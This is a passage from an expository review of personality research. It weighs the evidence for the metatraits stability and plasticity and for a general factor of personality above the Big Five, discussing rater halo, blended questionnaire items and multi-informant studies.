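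The evidence for plasticity was weaker than this summary suggests. Replication Index's *No Evidence for A Higher-Order Plasticity Factor* reports that, with the Big Five Inventory, extraversion and openness loaded .59 and .40 on plasticity, which gives a latent correlation of .24 between them. With the Mini-Markers, the loadings were .69 and .13, and the correlation was .09. Openness there shared less than 2 per cent of its variance with plasticity, so the factor was hardly common to the two traits.

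DeYoung also analysed both questionnaires in one model, which removes whatever is specific to either. The correlation was then .22, much closer to the figure from the Big Five Inventory than to the one from the Mini-Markers. This may be because the raters agreed better on the Big Five Inventory, which gave it more influence on the combined traits.

A correlation of .22 between extraversion and openness is small, but if the two traits load equally on plasticity, plasticity accounts for 22 per cent of the variance in each. DeYoung calls the metatraits "relatively weak factors", weaker than the Big Five.

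### Should the questionnaire matter?

DeYoung attributes Biesanz and West's result to their questionnaire, which produced poor agreement between raters. He expected this to be a general problem with single adjectives, which plausibly leave more room for interpretation than phrases do. He also expected lower agreement to go with weaker correlations among the Big Five. The comparison between the Big Five Inventory and the Mini-Markers supported both predictions.

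Low agreement reduces the raw correlations between raters, but the latent correlations already allow for that, because dividing by the agreement in the earlier equation cancels a, however small it is. If raters make more random errors on single adjectives, the latent correlation becomes less certain but should not become systematically smaller. Low agreement could therefore help explain why Biesanz and West found nothing significant. It does not explain why the Mini-Markers gave .09 and the Big Five Inventory .24 in the same 490 people, unless the difference is partly chance or the raters were agreeing about slightly different things.

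DeYoung later suggested a reason of that second kind in a comment on the Replication Index article. Saucier deliberately kept the correlations among the five traits low when he compiled the Mini-Markers. A list made this way would tend to leave out words that blend traits, such as "adventurous". If plasticity exists, leaving out those words would also remove some of what extraversion and openness share. DeYoung therefore regards the Mini-Markers as biased against the metatraits. He thinks the metatraits are supported by the fact that they still appeared when the analysis included a less biased questionnaire.

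Schimmack, who writes Replication Index, draws the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. A correlation between two broad traits should not depend on the choice of questionnaire. If it does, the likely source is the content of particular items, which scale scores cannot separate from the trait. On this view, the .24 may reflect how the Big Five Inventory measures extraversion and openness. Having four raters would not remove it, because all four answer the same items, and an item that mixes the two traits mixes them in everyone's ratings.

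The dispute then turned to which questionnaires are good enough to test the theory. DeYoung wrote that he would give up the idea of a factor above extraversion and openness if good indicators of one did not correlate with good indicators of the other. The reply was that DeYoung should provide a list of good indicators. This demand is fair, because without an independent standard each side can discount the results it dislikes. A questionnaire designed to keep traits apart is a poor test of whether they correlate, but finding a correlation on another questionnaire doesn't show that the questionnaire is unbiased.

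The Big Five Inventory and the Mini-Markers differ in format, in how well raters agree and in how their items were chosen. Any of these differences could explain the gap, so comparing only these two questionnaires cannot establish its cause.

The sample may matter as well as the questionnaire. In Replication Index, Schimmack examined self-ratings on the Big Five Inventory from a separate online sample. Extraversion and openness correlated at .18, about the same as extraversion and conscientiousness, which belong to different metatraits. Three of the four correlations that define the metatraits were weaker than in the self-ratings from DeYoung's participants.

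### German and Turkish students

In a later study, *A multigroup multitrait-multimethod study in two countries*, Şimşek, Koydemir and Schütz (2012) used the Big Five Inventory to collect ratings of 151 German and 72 Turkish students. The students rated themselves online and gave the email addresses of two people who knew them well. About two-thirds of these informants were very close friends and the rest were relatives.

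The study includes the full table of correlations for each country, so we can see how the correlation between each pair of traits changes with the rater. The first two columns below are averages of the German correlations, with neuroticism reversed. The last column gives the latent correlations that Şimşek and colleagues estimated for the two countries together.

| Pair of traits | Same rater, Germany | Different raters, Germany | Latent correlation, both countries |
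|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional stability and agreeableness | .44 | .27 | .53 |
| Agreeableness and conscientiousness | .28 | .16 | .38 |
| Emotional stability and conscientiousness | .22 | .11 | .28 |
| Extraversion and openness | .39 | .18 | .43 |
| Average of the six other pairs | .15 | .05 | .08 |

(One of the German correlations between neuroticism and conscientiousness seems to have lost its minus sign in print. Without that correction, the .22 would be .09.)

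All four pairs of traits that define the metatraits correlate less when different people rate the two traits, which is the effect of halo. But their correlations remain well above those of the other six pairs, whose average falls almost to zero. Halo specific to each rater can't produce this pattern, because it would disappear from all ten pairs.

In the German data, for example, extraversion and openness correlate .18 across raters. The raters agree at about .45 on extraversion and .52 on openness. To correct for their disagreement, we divide .18 by the square root of .45 × .52, which is .48. This gives a latent correlation of .38, close to the .43 for both countries.

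Şimşek and colleagues let the leftover parts of a rater's five scores correlate in any pattern, instead of representing each rater's bias as a single halo. This makes fewer assumptions than the equation above, because a rater who thinks a friend is lively but unreliable would not have to raise or lower all five scores together. It still assumes that the leftover parts of one rater's scores are unrelated to those of another rater's scores.

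They then ran the same kind of test as Biesanz and West, comparing a model with ten latent correlations to a model with none. The difference in chi-square was 43.32 in Germany and 61.91 in Turkey, each with 10 degrees of freedom, compared with 10.63 for Biesanz and West. A value above 18.3 is significant at the .05 level. Both samples were smaller than 256, so sample size cannot explain why they gave a clear result and Biesanz and West's did not.

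Replacing the ten correlations among the Big Five with two factors, stability and plasticity, hardly worsened the fit. Chi-square rose by 1.12 in Germany and 6.07 in Turkey, with five fewer parameters to estimate, and neither rise was significant. Two traits cannot determine their separate loadings, so Şimşek and colleagues assumed that extraversion and openness load equally on plasticity. If the latent correlation between these two traits is .43, both loadings would be about .66. The correlation between stability and plasticity was small, positive and not significant.

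The German correlations reported by Şimşek and colleagues suggest that the correlations among the Big Five come partly from rating bias, although the paper concludes that they do not. In the four main pairs of traits, the average correlation is .33 when one person rates both traits and .18 when different people rate them. Some of that drop comes from ordinary disagreement between raters. But the other six pairs have little true correlation, so most of the .15 found within a single rater's answers is probably halo.

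The Turkish results should be read with more caution. The students' ratings of agreeableness correlated .83 with their second informants' ratings. The questionnaire's reliabilities in Turkey were between .74 and .85, and two scores with a reliability of .85 can correlate only about .85 even if both raters see the person identically. Across all five traits, the students' ratings correlated .71 on average with the second informants' ratings and .52 with the first informants'. Chance may have contributed in a sample of 72, but some students and informants may also have discussed their answers. Their ratings would then not be independent, and any halo they shared would count as part of the trait. The German agreement, from .40 to .60, is less suspicious, and the two groups of traits appear there too.

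The students also chose their own informants, which is another reason for caution. A friend chosen this way probably likes the student and has heard how the student describes themselves. Close friends and relatives usually know a person better than strangers do, which improves agreement, but they are also more likely to share that person's view of themselves.

### Is stability just emotional stability?

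A single study's results depend heavily on who took part and which questionnaire they filled in. In *Separating Method Factors and Higher Order Traits of the Big Five* (2012), Chang, Connelly and Geeza pooled correlations between raters from many studies and found that the method of measurement considerably inflates the correlations among the Big Five. The traits still correlated modestly after they allowed for this. A model with stability and plasticity fitted acceptably, but a model with a single general factor did not.

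They also found that stability overlapped heavily with emotional stability, and plasticity with extraversion. So even if the correlations are real and not a product of halo, there may be no higher level above the five traits. Emotional stability might make people more agreeable and conscientious, because someone who is rarely upset has less reason to snap at others or abandon a dull task. Extraversion might likewise lead people into new experiences that make them more open. "Stability" and "plasticity" would then be new names for emotional stability and extraversion.

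If emotional stability is the only link between agreeableness and conscientiousness, their correlation should equal the product of their correlations with emotional stability. In the latent correlations that Şimşek and colleagues report for students, that product is .53 × .28 = .15, but agreeableness and conscientiousness correlate at .38. In these students, then, the two traits share a good deal that emotional stability doesn't explain.

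Agreeableness also loaded most strongly on stability in both countries, whereas emotional stability loaded most strongly in DeYoung's 2006 study, so stability in these samples is not the same as emotional stability. Şimşek and colleagues report that emotional stability had the weakest loading of the three traits, but the loadings calculated from their latent correlations are about .85 for agreeableness, .62 for emotional stability and .45 for conscientiousness.

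This change in the leading trait is also a problem for the two-factor account. DeYoung's cybernetic account relies on emotional stability as the core of the metatrait. If the strongest trait is sometimes agreeableness, the factor in those samples may have more to do with getting on with other people, which is closer to Digman's idea of socialisation. The same three traits can correlate in every study for different reasons. Şimşek and colleagues note that differences in the leading trait might require a new interpretation of the factors.

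Plasticity has no equivalent check because it includes only two traits, extraversion and openness, so there is only one correlation to explain. That correlation could come from a common cause or from a direct effect of one trait on the other. More raters give a better estimate of the correlation but don't help distinguish between these explanations.

### The 2026 test

The most recent multi-informant test is a 2026 study by DeYoung and colleagues. Participants rated themselves and were also rated by their peers, according to *Stability and Plasticity*, which Pham wrote for the University of Minnesota, where DeYoung works. Both metatraits remained after corrections for rater bias, acquiescence and blended items. The study is relevant to the dispute about questionnaires because it included ratings on trait words.

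Someone who gives 4 out of 5 to both "quiet" and "talkative" is mostly showing a preference for high numbers, a tendency called acquiescence. DeYoung and colleagues corrected for it by *ipsatization*, which in its simplest form means subtracting each rater's average answer from all of that rater's answers. Each score then shows only how the rater's answer for that word compares with their average.

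To handle blended items, they used factor models in which every item can load on more than one trait, so an item that mixes two traits need not raise the correlation between those traits. This addresses the objection that the same item can mislead all four raters.

The metatraits appeared in research that included trait words, so it is harder to argue that they are peculiar to the Big Five Inventory. This result also suggests that they can appear even when traits are measured with single adjectives. Raters may agree little on any one adjective, but averaging enough adjectives reduces the error, so the result is compatible with DeYoung's earlier explanation of Biesanz and West's findings.

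The correlation between the two metatraits was less consistent. DeYoung's 2006 study found none, and Şimşek and colleagues found a small, nonsignificant one. Helena Slobodskaya's 2011 study, which Şimşek and colleagues cite, found a slight positive correlation in ratings of adolescents by themselves and others. The 2026 study found a correlation in some analyses, but not reliably. All these results are well below the Toronto figure of about .5.

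None of the three corrections removes beliefs that all the raters share. If both Americans and Croatians assume that calm people are kind, ratings of calmness and kindness will correlate in both countries, and ipsatization will not remove that correlation. Allowing an item to load on two traits will not remove it either, because the shared belief can affect every item of a trait. Studies that add information from outside the ratings, such as the comparison of twins by McCrae and colleagues, can better test this possibility.

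Biesanz and West reported a null result, but three separate research teams have since reported positive ones. Biesanz and West's study is still good evidence that most of the correlation in a single person's ratings can come from the rater. It is weaker evidence that the traits are completely unrelated, because it had limited power to detect small correlations and the later studies found positive results.

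| Study | People rated | Raters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biesanz and West, 2004, repeated self-ratings | 339 students | The students, more than once | Traits clearly correlated |
| Biesanz and West, 2004, several raters | 256 students | Self, peer and parent | Different traits correlated .30 within a rater and .05 across raters; no significant latent correlation |
| DeYoung, 2006 | 490 adults | Four for each person | Both metatraits, independent of each other; extraversion and openness correlated .24 on the Big Five Inventory, .09 on the Mini-Markers and .22 on both together |
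| Chang and colleagues | Samples from many studies | Different raters, pooled across studies | Modest correlations; two metatraits fitted acceptably but overlapped heavily with emotional stability and extraversion |
| Şimşek and colleagues | 151 German and 72 Turkish students | Self and two friends or relatives | Both metatraits, with no significant correlation between them; extraversion and openness correlated .43 |
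| DeYoung and colleagues, 2026 | American and Croatian samples, plus pooled data | Self and peers | Both metatraits after three corrections; no consistent correlation between them |

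## Is there a general factor above the two?

Stability and plasticity correlate at about .4 to .5 in the Toronto samples and Digman's pooled studies when one person supplies all the ratings. Psychologists proposed these two metatraits because the Big Five correlate, and the same reasoning leads to a single factor above both. But this factor has the same effect on one person's ratings as halo, the rater's tendency to judge someone favorably or unfavorably on every trait.

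### The case for a single factor

*A general factor of personality* (Musek, 2007) was the first study mainly about such a factor, which Musek called the Big One. Its three samples, of 301, 185 and 285 people, each answered a different Big Five questionnaire. In most of the analyses, the standard rules for choosing the number of factors supported one rather than two. When Musek extracted two factors and let them correlate, the correlations between stability and plasticity ranged from .20 to .48.

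*Generalni faktor osebnosti in nova strukturna teorija osebnosti* (Musek, 2011), a Slovene review of this work, prints one of the correlation tables as a fairly typical case. With neuroticism reversed, all ten correlations are positive. The four correlations between traits in the same metatrait average .43. The six between traits in different metatraits average .33, and would be near 0 if stability and plasticity were independent. One of these six, between emotional stability and extraversion, is .53.

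A single factor fitted to that table has loadings of about .80 for emotional stability, .68 for extraversion, .60 for agreeableness, .51 for conscientiousness and .47 for openness. It reproduces most of the correlations fairly well. The main exception is the correlation between extraversion and openness, which is .44 in the table but .32 according to the loadings. So even in this table, those two traits share something that the general factor doesn't account for.

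Rushton and Irwing (2008) used much larger samples in *A General Factor of Personality (GFP) from two meta-analyses*. They fitted a three-level model to Digman's 14 studies, with 4,496 people in all. Emotional stability, agreeableness and conscientiousness loaded between .61 and .70 on stability, while extraversion loaded .77 and openness .55 on plasticity. Both metatraits loaded .67 on the general factor. A second collection of studies, with 4,000 people, gave a similar result.

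The square of .67 is .45, so the general factor accounts for 45 per cent of the variance in each metatrait. It explains less of the variance in the Big Five, about 20 per cent on average across the five traits. Extraversion's loading on the general factor is .77 × .67 = .52, and openness's is .55 × .67 = .37.

Rushton and Irwing thought that factors this strong, found in large data sets with well-fitting models, were unlikely to be artefacts. But a large sample reduces only chance error. If some people answer questionnaires more favourably than others, this will raise the correlations between traits as much in a sample of 4,000 as in one of 400.

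### Halo, alpha and beta in one model

The psychologist Edward Thorndike described halo in 1920. Anusic, Schimmack and colleagues (2009), in *The nature and structure of correlations among Big Five ratings*, combined it with Digman's two factors. In their halo-alpha-beta model, three factors produce the correlations among one rater's five scores for a person:

- Halo affects all five scores, raising or lowering them together (with neuroticism reversed).
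- Alpha, or stability, affects only emotional stability, agreeableness and conscientiousness.
- Beta, or plasticity, affects only extraversion and openness.

Whatever remains in each score is specific to that trait or is error.

Suppose that every trait loads .5 on its metatrait and .4 on halo, and that the two metatraits and halo are uncorrelated. Emotional stability and agreeableness share both alpha and halo, so they correlate at .5 × .5 + .4 × .4 = .41. Emotional stability and extraversion share only halo, so they correlate at .16. A researcher who leaves halo out of the model has to explain that .16 by letting the metatraits correlate, and will estimate their correlation at .16 ÷ .41 = .39. This happens to match the figure from Digman's pooled studies, although the example contains no general factor of personality.

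With several raters, researchers can estimate alpha, beta and halo for each rater and see which of them the raters agree on. The table extends the example to two raters, whose alpha factors correlate at .4, as do their beta factors. In the middle column, each rater's halo is unrelated to the other's. In the last column, the factor behind all five scores is a real quality of the person, and the raters agree on it as much as they do on alpha and beta.

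| Pair of traits | Same rater | Different raters, private halo | Different raters, real general factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same metatrait | .41 | .10 | .16 |
| Different metatraits | .16 | 0 | .06 |

Anusic and colleagues ran four analyses of this kind. Raters agreed moderately about alpha and beta, but halo was mainly specific to each rater. This result is close to the middle column, though raters may share a small part of halo.

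Three further studies examined halo. In self-ratings, it correlated highly with an established measure of evaluative bias. It was also stable when people answered again after a short interval, and it correlated more strongly with self-esteem than with people's ratings of their own Big Five traits. Anusic and colleagues took this to mean that halo is more than a habit of choosing flattering answers, and that people high in it really do think too well of themselves. On this reading, halo is a real psychological difference in how people see themselves rather than in how kind, reliable or curious they are.

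The evidence for alpha is weaker than the model's name suggests. Schimmack, who co-wrote the paper, recalls in Replication Index that DeYoung reviewed the manuscript and that the published model, which included alpha and beta, was a compromise. Alpha was hard to find in some of the data sets, including one that used the BFI-S, a short version of the Big Five Inventory, although beta did appear there. Replication Index also reports that Anusic and colleagues could not identify alpha when they modelled the Big Five as latent factors instead of using scale scores. Schimmack suspects that the cause is blended items, such as agreeableness items that also reflect neuroticism.

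### Why DeYoung stops at two

DeYoung concludes that stability and plasticity are the top of the hierarchy. If they are unrelated once several people rate each person, as in the 2006 study, there is no correlation for a higher factor to explain. Schimmack considers the Big One refuted by that study, which came out a year before Musek proposed the factor, because it seems to exist in each rater's view of a person but not in the views that raters share.

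The later evidence is mostly consistent with this, including Chang and colleagues' finding that a general factor alone did not fit, but the estimated correlation between stability and plasticity is not exactly zero. The latent correlations for the German and Turkish students imply a value of about .2, though it was not statistically significant. If a general factor caused this correlation, it would explain about a fifth of the variance in each metatrait and less than a tenth in the average Big Five trait.

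### How strong is a general factor?

In *A methodological critique of claims for a general factor of personality* (2010; published as an article in 2013), Revelle and Wilt objected to how proponents had measured the factor's strength. Their objection applies even to ratings free of the halo effect.

Proponents of a general factor had pointed to the size of the first factor, the metatraits' loadings on the general factor, and the correlation between the metatraits. Revelle and Wilt show that none of these measures how much a general factor contributes to the scores. Their alternative, *omega hierarchical*, is the share of the total score's variance that comes from the general factor. To calculate it, a researcher adds up the loadings of all the measured variables on the general factor, squares the sum, and divides the result by the variance of the total score.

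One of their examples has six variables in two groups of three. The average correlation is .30 and the first factor is the same size in every row of the table, but the general factor's share of the variance ranges from most of it to none.

| Correlation within groups | Correlation between groups | Omega hierarchical |
|---|---|---|
| .30 | .30 | .72 |
| .45 | .20 | .49 |
| .60 | .10 | .25 |
| .75 | 0 | 0 |

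Proponents often compare the general factor of personality with general intelligence, the factor behind the positive correlations among tests of mental ability. Musek notes that in a 2005 study by Lazar Stankov, personality measures correlated .28 on average, compared with .23 for ability measures. But Revelle and Wilt's table shows that such averages reveal little about the strength of a general factor. They use omega hierarchical, the share of variance in a total score that comes from the general factor, and calculate a value of .74 for a classic set of nine ability tests. Rushton and Irwing's loadings give only about .45 for a total "good personality" score on the Big Five.

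Even .45 depends on the assumption, made in Rushton and Irwing's solution, that the two metatraits load equally on the general factor. A factor above only two metatraits needs such an assumption because one correlation can't determine two loadings. Beta has the same weakness. In another of Revelle and Wilt's examples, two lower factors correlate about .1, which is consistent with general-factor loadings of .3 and .3, of 1 and .1, or of .1 and 1. These three solutions fit the data identically, but their omega hierarchical values are .09, .41 and .36, respectively.

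Musek (2017), in *GFP in the Cross-Cultural Context*, calculated omega hierarchical for 12 sets of Big Five correlations from several countries. With two factors beneath the general one, the values ran from .25 to .65 and averaged about .4. With three, they ran from .48 to .73 and averaged nearly .6. But Revelle and Wilt point out that five scores support no more than two lower factors, because the correlations can't determine all the quantities in a model with three. The two-factor values are therefore the better guide, and they suggest a general factor of moderate strength that varies a good deal between data sets.

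Revelle and Wilt add that omega hierarchical comes out too high when researchers can choose the direction of scoring. The right answers on an ability test fix its direction, but a personality scale can be scored either way, and reversing some scales can turn a mixture of positive and negative correlations into uniformly positive ones. Reversing neuroticism in the Big Five is a natural and fairly reasonable choice, but it makes the high end of every scale the desirable end, and halo moves scores in the same direction.

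Musek replies that the correlations are, if anything, too low, because the people who built Big Five questionnaires removed many items that reflect more than one trait. But putting those items back would raise the correlations between scales even if the traits were unrelated.

### The reply from social effectiveness

Proponents argue that the general factor predicts too much outside the questionnaire to be a bias. *Establishing the Substantive Interpretation of the GFP* (Hengartner, van der Linden and Dunkel, 2017) describes it as social effectiveness. People high in it want to behave in socially desirable ways and are good at doing so, which helps them get along with others and get ahead. This would explain why the desirable ends of the five traits go together, since calmness, kindness, reliability, sociability and curiosity can all help in dealing with people.

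The evidence that the general factor is more than a rating bias includes a meta-analysis in which it correlated .88 with trait emotional intelligence and .28 with ability emotional intelligence. Trait emotional intelligence is measured by asking people to describe their own emotional skills, and ability emotional intelligence by testing those skills. The .88 is weak evidence because the general factor measure also relies on self-description, so someone with an inflated self-image will score high on both. The .28 is more informative. It is much smaller, as one would expect if a good part of the factor is halo, the bias that comes from an inflated self-image, but halo alone would not obviously make anyone better at a test.

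Hengartner and colleagues also cite evidence that peers rate people who score high on the general factor as more likeable and popular, and that violent offenders score lower. Peers' ratings, like the supervisors' ratings of job performance mentioned earlier, are better evidence than self-ratings because a flattering self-description cannot directly raise someone else's rating. But agreeable people would be likeable even if agreeableness were unrelated to openness. The link with popularity supports a factor above the metatraits only if the total score predicts popularity because of what all five traits share, and not just because it includes agreeableness and extraversion.

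The paper also draws on research into personality disorders, where psychiatrists have long found a general dimension of severity that goes with poor social functioning. This dimension is plausibly related to the general factor, but Hengartner and colleagues knew of no direct test of the link.

Their evidence from animals fits less well. They describe a dimension running from bold, aggressive and impulsive animals to sociable, cautious and self-controlled ones, and equate the second end with a high general factor. But a high general factor should combine kindness and self-control with extraversion and openness, which are closer to boldness and exploration than to caution. The animal dimension looks more like stability, or stability with low plasticity. They also acknowledge a study that found no general factor in chimpanzees, orang-utans or rhesus macaques, although they object that the traits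 it analysed were too broad.

A similar doubt applies to some of Musek's human results. Musek factor-analysed the average Big Five scores of 56 countries and found that conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism loaded .87, .75 and .65 on the general factor, ignoring sign. Extraversion loaded only .29 and openness .24. The data compare countries rather than people, but a factor with these loadings is mostly stability.

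### What happens when researchers remove social desirability?

If the general factor reflects a wish to look good, it should shrink when researchers control for that wish. Musek's review *The General Factor of Personality: Ten Years After* (2017) tests this with a social desirability scale, which measures how favourably people present themselves. Musek removed the part of each correlation that the scale could explain, and the general factor remained. Emotional stability's loading fell from .71 to .61 and agreeableness's from .59 to .48, while extraversion's rose from .50 to .59. Openness loaded only .16 before and .21 after, so the factor was hardly general in either case.

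Musek also argues that social desirability is closer to a personality trait than to a style of answering. People who behave better than others will truthfully give desirable answers, so removing social desirability would remove part of what the questionnaire should measure. This is a reasonable objection to treating the scale as pure bias, but it also means the test can't show how much bias is left.

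The correlations changed unevenly, which Musek does not discuss. All three correlations within stability fell: from .44 to .34 for emotional stability and agreeableness, from .30 to .24 for emotional stability and conscientiousness, and from .24 to .16 for agreeableness and conscientiousness. The correlations involving extraversion or openness barely changed. Removing a bias that raises all five scores should have reduced those correlations too. The scale seems to have measured a kind of self-presentation related mainly to stability, and it may have missed another kind.

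### Two ways of flattering oneself

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of self-enhancement, the tendency to see or present oneself too favourably. In *moralistic* self-enhancement, people exaggerate communal qualities, such as being considerate, dutiful and self-controlled. In *egoistic* self-enhancement, they exaggerate agentic qualities, such as being confident, talented and influential. Someone may do a lot of one and little of the other. For example, a churchgoer might deny ever having told a lie but make no claim to brilliance.

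Moralistic and egoistic bias resemble stability and plasticity, so two separate clusters of traits could reflect bias, just as a general factor could reflect halo, which raises all five scores. Moralistic bias would raise agreeableness, conscientiousness and probably emotional stability, and egoistic bias would raise extraversion and openness. Suppose that each trait loads .5 on its own kind of bias, that the two kinds are unrelated, and that the traits themselves are uncorrelated. Self-ratings will then correlate .25 within each group and 0 between the groups, exactly as they would with two independent metatraits. When fitted to self-ratings, the halo-alpha-beta model would treat these biases as alpha and beta.

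*Alpha and Beta traits and egoistic and moralistic self-enhancement* (2013) describes an attempt to separate bias from substance. In this study, 416 Italian adults, with an average age of 41, completed questionnaires on the Big Five and on both kinds of self-enhancement. Acquaintances also rated them on the two self-enhancement measures. The researchers could then divide the self-reports into three parts:

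- *Substance* is the part of a self-enhancement score on which the person and the acquaintances agree. If a man claims always to keep his promises and people who know him say the same, his answer probably reflects something about him.
- *Response bias* is the tendency to exaggerate agentic or communal qualities beyond what acquaintances confirm.
- *Halo* is whatever runs through all of a person's self-reports, whichever quality they concern.

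Alpha and beta both correlated with the substantive part. Alpha was related mostly to moralistic self-enhancement, and beta mostly to egoistic self-enhancement. People high in alpha, for example, tended to have a moralistic side that their acquaintances also noticed. But response bias and halo also explained a substantial portion of the variance in both metatraits. The metatraits in these self-reports were therefore partly real and partly exaggerated, and the exaggeration fell into the same two groups.

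Alpha and beta came entirely from self-reports in this study because acquaintances did not rate the Big Five, so a large contribution from bias is unsurprising. But private self-flattery cannot explain the weaker clusters that remained in most of the multi-informant studies.

But friends may come to share a person's self-image. If the entrepreneur's friends believe his boasts and the churchgoer's friends believe hers, the two biases would produce two uncorrelated clusters across raters as well.

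## Could items that mix two traits produce the two factors?

Items that blend two traits, such as "adventurous", are a flaw in the questionnaire rather than the rater, so they affect everyone's answers. In *Higher-order factors of personality*, Ashton, Lee, Goldberg and de Vries argue that such items could produce the two factors by themselves if they reflect both traits in the same direction (same-signed blends).

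### How one item links two scales

Suppose that extraversion and openness are independent and a questionnaire has four items for each. "Sociable", "talkative" and "lively" load .7 on extraversion, and "curious", "imaginative", "artistic" and "inventive" load .7 on openness. The remaining item, "adventurous", loads .5 on both traits but counts only towards the extraversion score.

"Sociable" then has a correlation of 0 with every openness item, because they share no factor. "Adventurous" correlates .5 × .7 = .35 with each of them. Across the two scales, the correlations between items add up to 4 × .35 = 1.40. To get the correlation between the total scores, we divide 1.40 by the square root of the product of their variances. The variance of a total score is the number of items plus twice the sum of the correlations among them:

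Extraversion: 4 + 2 × (3 × .49 + 3 × .35) = 9.04

Openness: 4 + 2 × (6 × .49) = 9.88

Correlation between the scales: 1.40 ÷ √(9.04 × 9.88) = .15

If "lively" also loaded .5 on each trait, the correlation would rise to .30. If it instead loaded .5 on extraversion and -.5 on openness, it would cancel the effect of "adventurous", and the correlation would be 0. Blended items can therefore produce the two factors only if same-signed blends outnumber opposite-signed ones or are stronger.

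Adding raters does not remove the effect. Suppose a mother's answers supply the extraversion score and a friend's answers supply the openness score. Both answer based on the student's actual traits, with errors they do not share. The mother's rating of "adventurous" still reflects the student's openness, so the correlation is still .15. The mother and the friend would agree at about .78 on each scale, and correcting for this imperfect agreement raises the estimate to .19. DeYoung's four-rater study found .22 when it combined two questionnaires, so one blended item in four could produce nearly all of that correlation.

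The correlations between individual items differ under the two explanations. In this example, three extraversion items have no correlation with the openness items and one correlates .35 with them. If a common cause instead produced the same .15 correlation between the scales, and every item loaded .7 on its own trait, each extraversion item would correlate about .09 with each openness item.

### Are there enough blends?

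Words that blend two traits are common. In *Integration of the Big Five and Circumplex Approaches to Trait Structure*, Hofstee, de Raad and Goldberg (1992) mapped 540 trait adjectives onto ten circles, one for each pair of Big Five traits. The scheme allows for 45 groups of words, 40 of which mix two traits, and 34 of the 45 were well defined in the data.

Questionnaires contain many blends too. In *A facet atlas*, Schwaba, Rhemtulla and colleagues (2020) examined 268 scales from 13 questionnaires, each measuring a facet, which is a trait narrower than the Big Five, such as warmth or imagination. Most facets blended two or more of the Big Five. Some questionnaires put warmth under extraversion and others under agreeableness, a choice Schwaba and colleagues regard as somewhat arbitrary.

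Even many blends would produce the two factors only if they linked the right traits. Schwaba and colleagues mention an earlier search by Woods and Anderson, who found facets that blended most combinations of the Big Five but very few that combined agreeableness with conscientiousness in either direction. Those two traits correlate in nearly every study of the metatraits, and direct blends of them seem too rare to be the main reason. Items that mix each trait with emotional stability could still link the two indirectly.

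Emotional stability and agreeableness have the opposite problem, because many blends, such as "sensitive" and "sentimental", describe people who are agreeable but easily upset. In Replication Index, DeYoung points out that there are enough such words to define a separate factor in the HEXACO model, a six-trait rival to the Big Five. These blends should reduce the correlation between agreeableness and emotional stability, yet it is usually positive. DeYoung calls the reasons that Ashton and colleagues give for an excess of same-signed blends "just-so stories".

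### The tests by Ashton and colleagues

Ashton and colleagues compared the two explanations in three samples that had answered the Big Five Aspect Scales. DeYoung, Quilty and Peterson introduced this questionnaire in *Between Facets and Domains*. They factor-analysed 75 facet scales from 481 people and found that each of the Big Five divides into two related parts, or aspects. Extraversion, for example, divides into assertiveness and enthusiasm, and the fifth trait into openness and intellect. The questionnaire's 100 items measure the ten aspects, which gives researchers two scores per trait to test their models on.

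In the higher-order model, each aspect loaded only on its own trait, and the metatraits linked the traits. In the blended model, which fitted better, the five traits were independent, but some aspects loaded on a second trait.

According to DeYoung, this result was almost guaranteed. Psychologists already knew that narrow traits seldom belong to only one of the Big Five, so a model that forbids secondary loadings will fit badly whether or not there are metatraits. Ashton and colleagues had also used the data to choose which secondary loadings to allow. They took the five with the largest modification indices, which estimate how much adding each loading would improve the fit. Richardson, Bates and colleagues (2025) are critical of higher-order factors, but in *Are Higher-Order Constructs in Evolutionary Psychology Attributable to Omitted Cross-Loading Bias?* they agree that this method tends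 to fit a model too closely to one sample.

DeYoung's more serious objection is that three of the five secondary loadings the method chose linked a stability trait to a plasticity trait. Such loadings help explain correlations between the two groups of traits, but the metatraits are supposed to explain correlations within each group. The only secondary loading for an aspect of neuroticism came from extraversion, so the blended model did little to explain why emotional stability correlates with agreeableness and conscientiousness. A fairer test would be to give both models the same secondary loadings and check whether the traits still correlate.

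In another analysis, Ashton and colleagues found markers of the six HEXACO factors that did not correlate with each other. This is harder to reconcile with strong metatraits, but it is weaker evidence against stability than it seems. According to DeYoung, Ashton accepts that HEXACO's emotionality and agreeableness are the Big Five's neuroticism and agreeableness rotated by 45 degrees. Emotionality is then roughly the sum of neuroticism and agreeableness, and HEXACO agreeableness is roughly agreeableness minus neuroticism. The sum and difference of two scores with equal variance are always uncorrelated, so these two HEXACO factors can be uncorrelated however strongly the two Big Five traits correlate. Extraversion and openness keep much the same positions in both models, so their uncorrelated markers are better evidence against plasticity.

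Schimmack accepts Ashton and colleagues' general point, without defending the particular model they tested, and has looked for blended items in two online samples. On the Big Five Inventory, two extraversion items had small loadings on openness, and one openness item had a small loading on extraversion in the wrong direction. Blended items were more common among the stability traits, where four of the nine agreeableness items also loaded on neuroticism.

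Few items blend extraversion and openness, which counts against both blended items and plasticity as explanations. On the other questionnaire, the extraversion and openness scales correlated only .13. They loaded .37 and .40 on favourable self-description, which would by itself produce a correlation of .15 and leave nothing for blended items or plasticity to explain. DeYoung replies that Schimmack's factor for favourable self-description also removes real differences in self-esteem and depression, which he thinks would hide stability in particular.

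### One data set and two answers

In 2020 Schimmack and DeYoung analysed the same data and disagreed about whether extraversion and openness correlate at all. David Condon and William Revelle had collected and published the data, which came from tens of thousands of people who each answered some of more than 600 personality items. In Replication Index, Schimmack used these items to measure seven facets of extraversion, such as sociability and assertiveness, and eight of openness, such as imagination and artistic interests. He started with ten items for each facet and kept the best four or five, dropping those that fitted poorly or reflected another facet too strongly.

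All the extraversion facets correlated positively with one another, as did all the openness facets. Of the 56 correlations between an extraversion facet and an openness facet, 24 were above .10, 12 were below -.10, and the other 20 were close to zero. Fantasy and progressive attitudes tended to go with low extraversion. Novelty seeking, which Schimmack had included as an openness facet, correlated strongly with every extraversion facet.

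A model with one factor for extraversion and one for openness did not fit the data. Schimmack added secondary loadings for a few facets and let some pairs of facets correlate beyond what the factors explained. The revised model fitted nearly as well as one in which all 15 facets could correlate freely. Novelty seeking loaded on both factors, more strongly on extraversion, and the correlation between the factors was slightly negative but close to zero.

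DeYoung ran an exploratory factor analysis on Schimmack's published correlations, which allowed every facet to load on both factors. With an oblique rotation (oblimin), the factors correlated .27. If extraversion and openness load equally on plasticity, that correlation implies a loading of about .5 for each.

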